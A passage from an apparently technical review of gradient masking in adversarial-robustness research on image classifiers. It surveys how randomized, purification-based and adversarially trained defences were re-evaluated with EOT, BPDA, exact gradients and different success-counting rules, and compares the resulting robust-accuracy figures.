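Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise. With one sample per step, 54% of the steps in this example go the right way and 46% go the wrong way. After 500 steps, the value has moved a net 40 steps or so in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 22, so it is on the correct side of its starting point about 96% of the time. This assumes that the mean gradient stays the same and that the value never reaches the edge of the budget.

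The average gradient can also mislead an attack. If the gradient is +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, the mean is zero and the attack doesn't move, although a move in either direction might fool half of the runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that EOT has this problem with some random defences, and propose concentrating on the runs that are easiest to fool.

### Counting success against a random model

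A deterministic model classifies an input either rightly or wrongly. A random model may do both on successive runs, so its robust accuracy depends on the counting rule. Suppose an altered image fools the model in 30% of runs:

| Rule for a successful attack | Chance that this image counts |
|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run | 30% |
| Wrong in at least one of 10 runs | 97% |
| Wrong in more than half of 10 runs | 5% |
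| Wrong in all 10 runs | 0.0006% |

The right rule depends on how people will use the model. Someone trying to get spam past a filter can send the same message repeatedly and needs only one success, so any failure of the filter matters. If the defender runs the model several times and takes a majority vote, the attacker has to fool most of the runs.

Counting any failure also counts errors that the attack did not cause. A model that misclassifies an unaltered image one time in ten has a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten runs. Researchers who use this rule therefore need to apply it to the unaltered images too.

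### Random resizing and stochastic pruning

One defence that Athalye and colleagues re-examined enlarges each 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, filling the rest with zeros. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised one image against a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They considered an attack on a larger set computationally impossible.

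Covering every combination was unnecessary. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, so its images often failed under other combinations. With EOT, the accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero at ε = 0.031. They counted an image as a success only if the model misclassified it in all 10 runs. The model also assigned every image in their test to the wrong class they had chosen for it.

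Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network. In each layer, it sets some activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. The original evaluation used only single-step gradient attacks, which gave the noise no chance to average out over several steps. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients per step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in the defence, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. When an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all 10 of 10 runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

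### k-winners-take-all

A deterministic network can produce equally erratic gradients. The k-winners-take-all defence replaces rectified linear units with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. Its designers intended these jumps to make gradient search useless.

Suppose a layer keeps the larger of two values and sets the other to zero, and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. The values (0.50, 0.49) give an output of 0.50, and (0.50, 0.51) give −0.51. At the first point, the gradient with respect to the second value is zero, so it gives no indication of the jump.

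With jumps like these, it matters what the attacker averages. Take a loss with a single input value:

L(x) = 2 · ⌊100x⌋/100 − x

Here ⌊100x⌋ is 100x rounded down. Between jumps the loss falls with a slope of −1, but at every hundredth it jumps up by 0.02, so on the whole it rises with a slope of +1. An attack that follows the gradient goes the wrong way, and averaging the gradients at nearby points still gives −1. The attacker has to average the losses instead and take the slope of that average:

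∇ₓ E[L(x + σu)] = E[(L(x + σu) − L(x)) · u] / σ

Here u is normally distributed noise and σ sets how far the samples spread. Like SPSA, this estimate needs only loss values. σ must be large enough for the samples to cover several jumps, but small enough that averaging over them doesn't hide the adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues confirmed that the loss surface of the k-winners-take-all network was extremely jagged. They broke the defence by estimating the slope of the loss from many randomly shifted copies of the input, and robust accuracy fell almost to zero. The jumps had hidden a smoother overall trend that the attack could follow to adversarial examples. Such an attack takes a lot of computation, because each loss value gives information about only one direction in a 3,072-dimensional input space.

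### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, combined randomness with a rough way of merging predictions. It has three parts.

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds noise to each, along with random shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all the copies together.
2. It attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network, so that one image produces several sets of logits.
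3. It merges these with a rule called CrossMax. From every logit it subtracts the highest logit in the same layer, and then the highest remaining value for the same class in any layer. Each class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers.

The designers claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They measured this with AutoAttack and did not need adversarial training. They also argued that gradient masking did not explain these results. When they started an attack from a blank image, aimed it at a class such as "cat" and put no limit on the size of the perturbation, the result had recognisable cat-like features. Networks that really are robust often have this property, and it showed that gradients could guide an attack far from its starting image.

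Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model from the released code. Under AutoAttack it had a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the figures published with the code. (The paper's higher figures came from larger models and longer training.)

They then plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction. The surface was full of spikes, mainly because of the model's randomness. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother but left a pronounced local optimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over the random choices also removed most of the roughness, though small spikes remained.

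In a second test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples at all. They retrained the model's last layer so that every test input was sure to have an adversarial example within the budget. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

The other obstacle was CrossMax, which computes each class's score from one layer's logits and a few maxima, so the gradient passes through only those entries. A slight change to the input can change which entries are used, and the gradient then switches direction. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the logits, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real model directly, although using a stand-in in both the forward and backward passes had worked badly against thermometer encoding and PixelDefend.

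| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More EOT samples, different step counts and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this and a similar Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

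Each figure is the average of ten runs on 100 test images, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues attacked every image, even those the model had misclassified before the attack, because the model might classify them correctly on the next run.

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the noise. On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax lowered the accuracy by 21 points, while adding EOT lowered it by only 5. The 5-point drop understates the value of averaging, because the next row of the table also raised the number of samples, to as many as 100 per step. In a separate test on 32 images, using enough samples was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

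The recognisable cat-like images were therefore poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but some networks that are not robust have them too. Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients and low robustness.

The first version of their report overstated the attack's strength because of a bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images from the corrected PGD attack and checked them with a separate script. The defence still failed, but it kept 11% and 14% accuracy.

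### Why diffusion-based purification is hard to attack

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. Diffusion-based purification uses one to clean an input before classifying it. It first mixes the image x with random noise,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which runs a large network and usually adds a little new noise. The hope is that the adversarial change disappears along with the noise. DiffPure, the best-known version, takes 100 such steps on CIFAR-10.

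The gradient therefore has to pass through 100 runs of a network, and it depends on all the random noise drawn during those runs. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every run for the backward pass, which takes too much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Early evaluations approximated the gradient instead.

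BPDA with the identity function standing in for the purifier's backward pass works on JPEG compression and blurring, but not on diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because diffusion purifiers are far from the identity. On unaltered images, the paper finds that they make much larger structured changes than JPEG compression and blurring do.

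DiffPure's designers computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats the removal of noise as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards in time. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) reports that the designers called the method only once for the whole process, and that calling it for each step gives a stronger attack.

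Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker can differentiate through all of the surrogate's steps, and then tests the finished images on the real process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with PGD and EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that also pulls the image back towards the original input at each step, fell from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06% with the surrogate.

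Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, which kept 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One possible reason is that Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and with a random model a fall in the loss may be only noise. But *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found almost no difference between Auto-PGD and PGD when both used exact gradients and 20 samples per step, so the step rule alone probably does not explain the gap.

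### Errors in the exact gradients

Checkpointing lets an attack compute exact gradients without using too much memory. The attack saves only the image after each denoising step, then reruns the steps one at a time in the backward pass to recover the other intermediate results. Du and colleagues found that this doubles the computing time but keeps the processor's memory use constant. The attack is still slow, because 100 attack steps with 20 samples each require running DiffPure's 100 denoising steps 2,000 times per image, not counting the backward passes.

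The rerun has to repeat the original computation exactly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, looked at earlier implementations and found several ways in which it did not, or in which the gradient was otherwise unreliable:

- A common software library stores the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the one a simple rerun would use. The rounding differences add up over 100 steps.
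- Code for guided purifiers such as GDMP ignored the guidance, the pull towards the original input. The input affects the result through this pull too, and because the pull is itself a gradient, the attack needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.
- The code for DiffHammer saved images from the short denoising steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been longer.
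- Most attacks averaged only 10 to 20 samples. On a test image, the variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 samples.

For the time error, Kassis and colleagues measured a difference between the faulty and correct gradients as large as the correct gradient, and concluded that the two were nearly at right angles. That does not follow, because a gradient with the right direction and twice the length would give the same figure, and PGD with sign steps ignores length. They also measured only one image. The attack results are better evidence that the gradient code mattered. Against DiffPure, robust accuracy under DiffHammer was 22.66% with DiffHammer's original gradient code and 10.16% with Kassis and colleagues' code, counting an image as broken if the defense failed in any of 10 runs.

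Once the gradients were correct, DiffHammer's selective strategy did not clearly help. When Kassis and colleagues used majority voting, DiffPure kept 38.28% accuracy under DiffHammer and 39.45% under the ordinary attack, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80%. These results weaken the case that averaging misleads attacks on these purifiers, although it could still mislead attacks on other models.

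The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack that omits the guidance gradients therefore has essentially no gradient to follow. In the corrected evaluation by Kassis and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs, and to 2.73% when a single failed run counted as a failure.

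### How robust is DiffPure?

The published figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from evaluations that differ in both the gradient and the counting rule. The last two rows use a larger classifier than the others.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Counting rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One run | 46.84% |
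| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 runs | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of 20 runs wrong | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 runs wrong | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of 10 runs wrong | 17.19% |

Better gradients account for the drop from about 70% to between 39% and 47%. Separate groups have obtained results in that range with different code. Most of the further drop to 17% comes from the counting rule, as the last two rows show.

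The groups disagree about that rule. Wang's and Kassis's groups consider a single run too lenient, because an attacker can resubmit an image. Du's group objects that stopping at the first failure can overstate the attack's strength, since the failure may be luck. They re-tested the images produced by *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on purifiers, which had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. Accuracy averaged 61.57% over 50 new runs per image. Both concerns are valid. Resubmission is a real risk for a deployed system that runs once per query, but one failed run is not enough to defeat a defender who averages many. Single-run results also vary more between repeats of an attack. In three repeats on the same 60 images, Du's group measured accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per image, but between 55% and 58% with 50.

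Exact gradients mattered even more for another purifier, which takes 1,500 small noisy steps guided by an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks. With exact gradients, Du and colleagues lowered its robust accuracy to 6.08%. They compare this with a published 54.90% under BPDA, but they had retrained the model with smoother units, so the fairer comparison is the 49.80% they measured under BPDA on the retrained model.

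Kassis and colleagues also report an attack that reduces DiffPure's accuracy to below 4%, even under a majority vote of 128 runs. The attack makes smooth changes over groups of neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not easily mask. But it limits the changes by perceptual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so the result does not show that DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 is near zero.

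### Replies from the defenders

Researchers who work on purification have largely accepted that the first robustness figures were too high. Some argue that the remaining robustness is worth improving, but disagree about its source. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. It concluded that purifiers resist attacks mainly by being unpredictable and do little to remove the adversarial change. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial changes as well as noise. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure with full gradients and many samples, found the earlier tests insufficient, and proposed a new purifier.

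Lee and Kim's improved method repeats the purification eight times, with less noise in the first rounds. Its robust accuracy was 55.82% under PGD with EOT, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure, but an adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 66.01% under PGD. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of adversarially trained networks lowered their robust accuracy, in one case from 69.03% to 58.24%.

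*TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, confirms that DiffBreak's smooth attack reduces a DiffPure variant to 0% and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. The paper also tests this purifier on images made to attack that variant, but a transferred attack like this is weaker than one designed for the purifier itself.

The quality of these tests still varies. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps, 20 samples per step and exact gradients, while *NADD* (2026) relies on the surrogate process. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the noise by fixing the random seed for both the defence and the attack, and claims 69.08% accuracy, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. But its attack used BPDA. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, 35 points higher than with their better gradients, so *PurSAMERE*'s claim needs a test with exact gradients.

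## Gradient masking that a network learns in training

Most of the masked gradients described so far come from something a designer added to the network, such as a rounding step, random noise or an activation function with jumps. Training alone can also produce gradients that lead away from a network's adversarial examples, even if the network is differentiable, deterministic and numerically sound. The best-studied cause is adversarial training with an attack that is too weak.

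### How training can weaken the attack

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over weights of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, an attack approximates the inner maximum. One-step adversarial training uses FGSM or a similar attack and minimises L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y) instead. The weights determine both the loss at each point and the point that FGSM produces, so training can lower this loss either by removing the adversarial examples or by making FGSM miss them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum.

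Suppose only one input value matters, and the attack can change it by an amount d of at most 0.1 in either direction. An undefended network has the margin 0.2 − 3d, so FGSM moves to d = 0.1, where the margin is −0.1. Training could flatten the slope to give 0.2 − d, which stays at or above 0.1 within the attack's range. Or it could add a small kink around the original input, so that the margin falls from 0.5 at d = −0.1 to 0.19 at −0.01, rises to 0.21 at 0.01, and falls again to −0.1 at 0.1. FGSM computes its gradient inside the kink, so it moves the wrong way, to d = −0.1, and misses the adversarial example at d = 0.1.

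With two classes, the cross-entropy at the point FGSM produces is 0.64 for the robust network and 0.47 for the one with the kink. One-step training minimizes this loss, so it favors the network with the kink, even though that network still misclassifies the input at d = 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against Step-LL, a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (Tramèr and colleagues write "within 19%", but they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares.) The adversarially trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary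 network, so they had not vanished.

The table shows how often each network misclassified images at a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained against Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL computed on a different network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps of Step-LL | 86.3% | 58.3% |

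A white-box attack should succeed more often than one transferred from another network, but on the adversarially trained network the transferred attack succeeded more often. Training had taught the network to recognise the attack's typical changes, and had also weakened the attack itself. Images that Step-LL computed on the trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

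The attack with the random step uses half its budget on a random change and then computes one gradient. It beat two gradient steps on the trained network, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse first step than a random change did. But on Inception ResNet v2, a second network with the same training, two gradient steps did slightly better than the random step (41.6% against 37.5%).

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training examples from attacks on other, fixed networks, because training cannot weaken those attacks. This reduced the masking. Inception v3's worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and Step-LL again reached 13% to 18% of the best known loss. But it did not make the network robust to white-box attacks. Those that used several steps or a random step still succeeded about as often as before.

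### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is still attractive because PGD training takes several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work if FGSM starts from a random point in the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 starts:

| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy |
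|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 50.69% |

Training took about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 with PGD. The first two rows show that the network was fairly robust before it lost all its robustness. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

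*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks the collapse in one training run. Around the 23rd pass through the training data (epoch 23), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for the stronger attack and the network's robustness had been real.

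The collapse differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it used for more than one class. This loss may be a cause of the collapse or only another symptom.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore compare the gradient at an input with the gradient at a random point nearby:

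gradient alignment = E[ cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)) ]

Here η is uniformly random within the budget, and the cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the one-value example, alignment is 1 for the robust network. With the kink, it is −0.8, because the gradient has the opposite sign at 90% of the points. In the CIFAR-10 run, where each input has thousands of values, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradients at neighbouring points had become nearly unrelated rather than opposite.

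Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters can collapse in this way. In one such network, a filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Slight noise then changed which rectified linear units were on, and therefore changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no individual filters were found to be responsible.

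They also investigated why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training examples more varied, since FGSM from the original image always moves every value by the full ε. But PGD training worked just as well when it used only changes of exactly ±ε (50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48%), so variety cannot be essential. A random start also reduces the average size of the change to about that of an FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that step size gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

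Random starts only move the problem to larger perturbation budgets. They raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Training with two steps of PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claims that multi-step adversarial training generally suffers from the degenerate minimum. The evidence that this happens with many steps of PGD is much weaker than with one or two, since later attacks have not overturned the results of Mądry and colleagues.

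### The collapse batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero. It began to fall 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD did, which is too short a warning to catch by measuring only once per epoch.

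A three-step PGD attack missed the collapse and gave a robust accuracy of 86%. Its steps were 2/255 long, so together they could move an input by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255.

Pan explains the collapse differently from Tramèr and colleagues. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from that average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. In Pan's account, the weights drift at random towards the masked solution, and training does not prevent this drift, though it does not favour that solution either.

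The measurement may understate how much training rewards masking. The training recipe used heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, so any improvement looks small as a percentage. Accuracy under FGSM also rose during the collapse, as expected if training rewards masking.

### Remedies

*SORA* (2026) groups many of the proposed remedies into random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training because it has to differentiate the gradient.

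Researchers later looked for penalties that take less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which took half the time, and then found that adding noise to the images was enough to prevent the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises training examples on which the attack has lowered the loss instead of raising it. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, as one would expect if kinks like the one above were forming around some images.

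*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in less than half the time of PGD training with averaged weights, which reached 50.49%.

These scores do not show which methods avoid the collapse, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under 10 steps of PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28%, although Pan found that it collapsed in all three runs under the same settings.

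Using PGD to choose between versions of a network can also select one with masked gradients. Networks trained with the regulariser ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation over three runs was 25 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two sound runs at about 47% and one failed run at about 3%. The same calculation puts the failed run at about 37% under PGD, so 50 steps would not have exposed the failure.

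Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets but in none of four runs with them, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with the resets. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. They also depend on a 10-step PGD attack to detect the drop, and the ELLE result suggests that such a check can miss some masking.

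### A front end that stays close to the identity

Masking can also arise when the training attack has many steps. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) froze an image classifier's weights and put a small denoising network in front of it. The denoiser consists of ordinary convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients flow. They trained the denoiser on examples generated by PGD for at most one epoch, at a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

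The classifiers kept their accuracy on unaltered images and became extremely resistant to gradient attacks. The table below shows results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Square, which is part of AutoAttack, is a random search that uses only the model's outputs. In the two ensemble rows, the model runs one of three networks, chosen at random each time, and the AutoAttack figure includes Square.

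| Model | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | not run |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 3% |

BPDA worked with the identity function as its approximation of the front end, because the front end changes images very little. Attacking the classifier without the front end and then transferring the adversarial images to the complete model also worked.

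Square broke a single model on CIFAR-10 but failed against the ensembles, even those without front ends. Square keeps a change to the image only if the loss improves. If a different network answers each query, the loss can rise or fall because the network changed, so the search accepts useless changes and rejects good ones. PGD avoids this problem on an ordinary ensemble because the three networks are similar enough to share adversarial examples. An ensemble with front ends resists both kinds of attack because the front ends block gradient attacks and random selection blocks Square.

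On ImageNet, Square reduced the ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy to 2% without front ends but only to 48% with them. The front ends were trained separately, so they may have hindered Square simply by making the ensemble's three members differ. Without front ends, the ensembles scored almost exactly the same as single networks for all four architectures. Their members were therefore probably copies of one downloaded network, so picking between them made no difference.

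The largest error came from a classifier already adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. A random ensemble of three such classifiers with front ends kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, when the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 71.1%. Transferred attacks reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

Boytsov and colleagues attribute the resistance to gradient masking, and their evidence is strong. On single models with front ends, Square and a gradient-free version of PGD did far better than ordinary PGD, whereas on adversarially trained networks without front ends, the gradient-free version did worse than ordinary PGD. The accuracy of models with front ends also stayed above zero when the attack could change every pixel to any value. Randomness alone does not explain the ensemble results, because AutoAttack with EOT worked well on ensembles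 of three very different networks without front ends.

It is less clear why this training produces masking. A check for numerical faults found no infinite or undefined gradients and no unusual number of very small ones. The experiments did not vary the skip connection, the learning rate or the length of training, so they don't show which of these matters.

BPDA's success shows that the fault lies in the front end's derivative. A function can be very close to the identity and still have a misleading derivative. For example, x + 0.001 · sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its derivative swings between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign at 44% of points. A slightly trained front end may behave similarly. With the classifier frozen and such a tiny learning rate, training probably could not have produced real robustness, but it could have produced small ripples that misdirect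 PGD.

### Differentially private training

Gradient masking sometimes appears even when training isn't meant to make a network resist attacks. Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example. It caps the length of each example's gradient at C, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC. A 2020 study reported that some settings of C and σ also made networks more robust to gradient attacks.

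In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) reproduced this on MNIST with one of two small networks. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate levelled off after about 10 steps and never reached 100%. The boundary attack, which needs only the predicted class, fooled these two private networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinarily trained network.

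PGD used an ℓ∞ budget, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of the boundary attack. But the boundary attack was the same for every network, and it fooled the apparently more robust ones much more easily. The private networks had more gradients of exactly zero, and their nonzero gradients were up to 20 times larger than those in the ordinary network. Boenisch and colleagues also found settings they could use to produce masking deliberately.

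The second architecture, LeNet, showed no such plateau, so private training does not always cause masking. Boytsov and colleagues note that the apparent gain in robustness occurred only on MNIST and only where accuracy under attack was already low. The result is therefore a clear example of accidental masking but weak evidence about large private models.

### Masking and poor local maxima

If gradient masking means only that a model's gradients do not lead to its adversarial examples, the term covers any loss surface with a poor local maximum, such as that of the toy classifier with the extra unit. Whether a model counts as masked then also depends on the attack. After catastrophic overfitting, the gradient at the original image does not lead FGSM to an adversarial example, but 10 steps of PGD usually find one.

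Gradient masking and poor local maxima differ in how far the gradient predicts the loss. In a strongly masked model, even a correct gradient predicts the loss only over a distance much shorter than the attack's steps, so following it may work no better than moving at random. On a smooth loss surface with poor local maxima, the gradient is reliable over much of the perturbation budget and the attack raises the loss, but it ends at a local maximum where the prediction is still correct.

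Gradient alignment measures this difference, which is a matter of degree. It is 1 for the linear toy classifier, 0.45 for the version with the extra unit at a budget of 0.05, and −0.8 for the network with the kink. An attack can still miss an adversarial example when alignment is high, because alignment is an average over random points, and an unusual region that fills 1% of the budget can lower it by at most 0.02.

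Alignment near zero, or a random first step that works better than a gradient step, is a sign of masking. If alignment is high but repeated runs end at very different losses, poor local maxima are more likely. Mosbach and colleagues' logit-pairing networks fall between these extremes, because their loss surfaces had many local maxima and attacks on them needed both long steps and thousands of starts.

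When a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based one failed, the cause may be gradient masking or a poor local maximum, since a random search can also escape local maxima. More starts and longer steps help with local maxima, while strong masking calls for a different gradient, taken from another network, from BPDA or from averaged losses. If every attack fails, these measurements cannot distinguish either problem from real robustness unless the evaluator already knows of an adversarial example that the attacks should have found.

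## Attacks that aim at the wrong function or contain code errors

An attack can easily raise its loss and still fail, because a higher loss does not necessarily make the real defence more likely to make a mistake. The attacked model may lack part of the defence, the loss may measure something other than the attack's success, or the code may contain an error. More steps and restarts rarely help, because the attack is already optimizing the wrong function well.

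### What makes an attack adaptive

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the rules of the test, such as the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues add that if the designers later change the defence, the attack must account for the new version. So no algorithm is adaptive in itself. BPDA is a sensible choice against a rounding step, but it can make an attack fail against a component that was already differentiable.

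By 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all new defences came with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose from three leading machine-learning conferences, and they needed no new techniques to do it. They write that almost all of the thirteen had faced adaptive attacks, but their case studies list three that had not. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without asking how theirs differed, or had combined several loss terms that were hard to optimise together. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

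### Leaving out part of the defence

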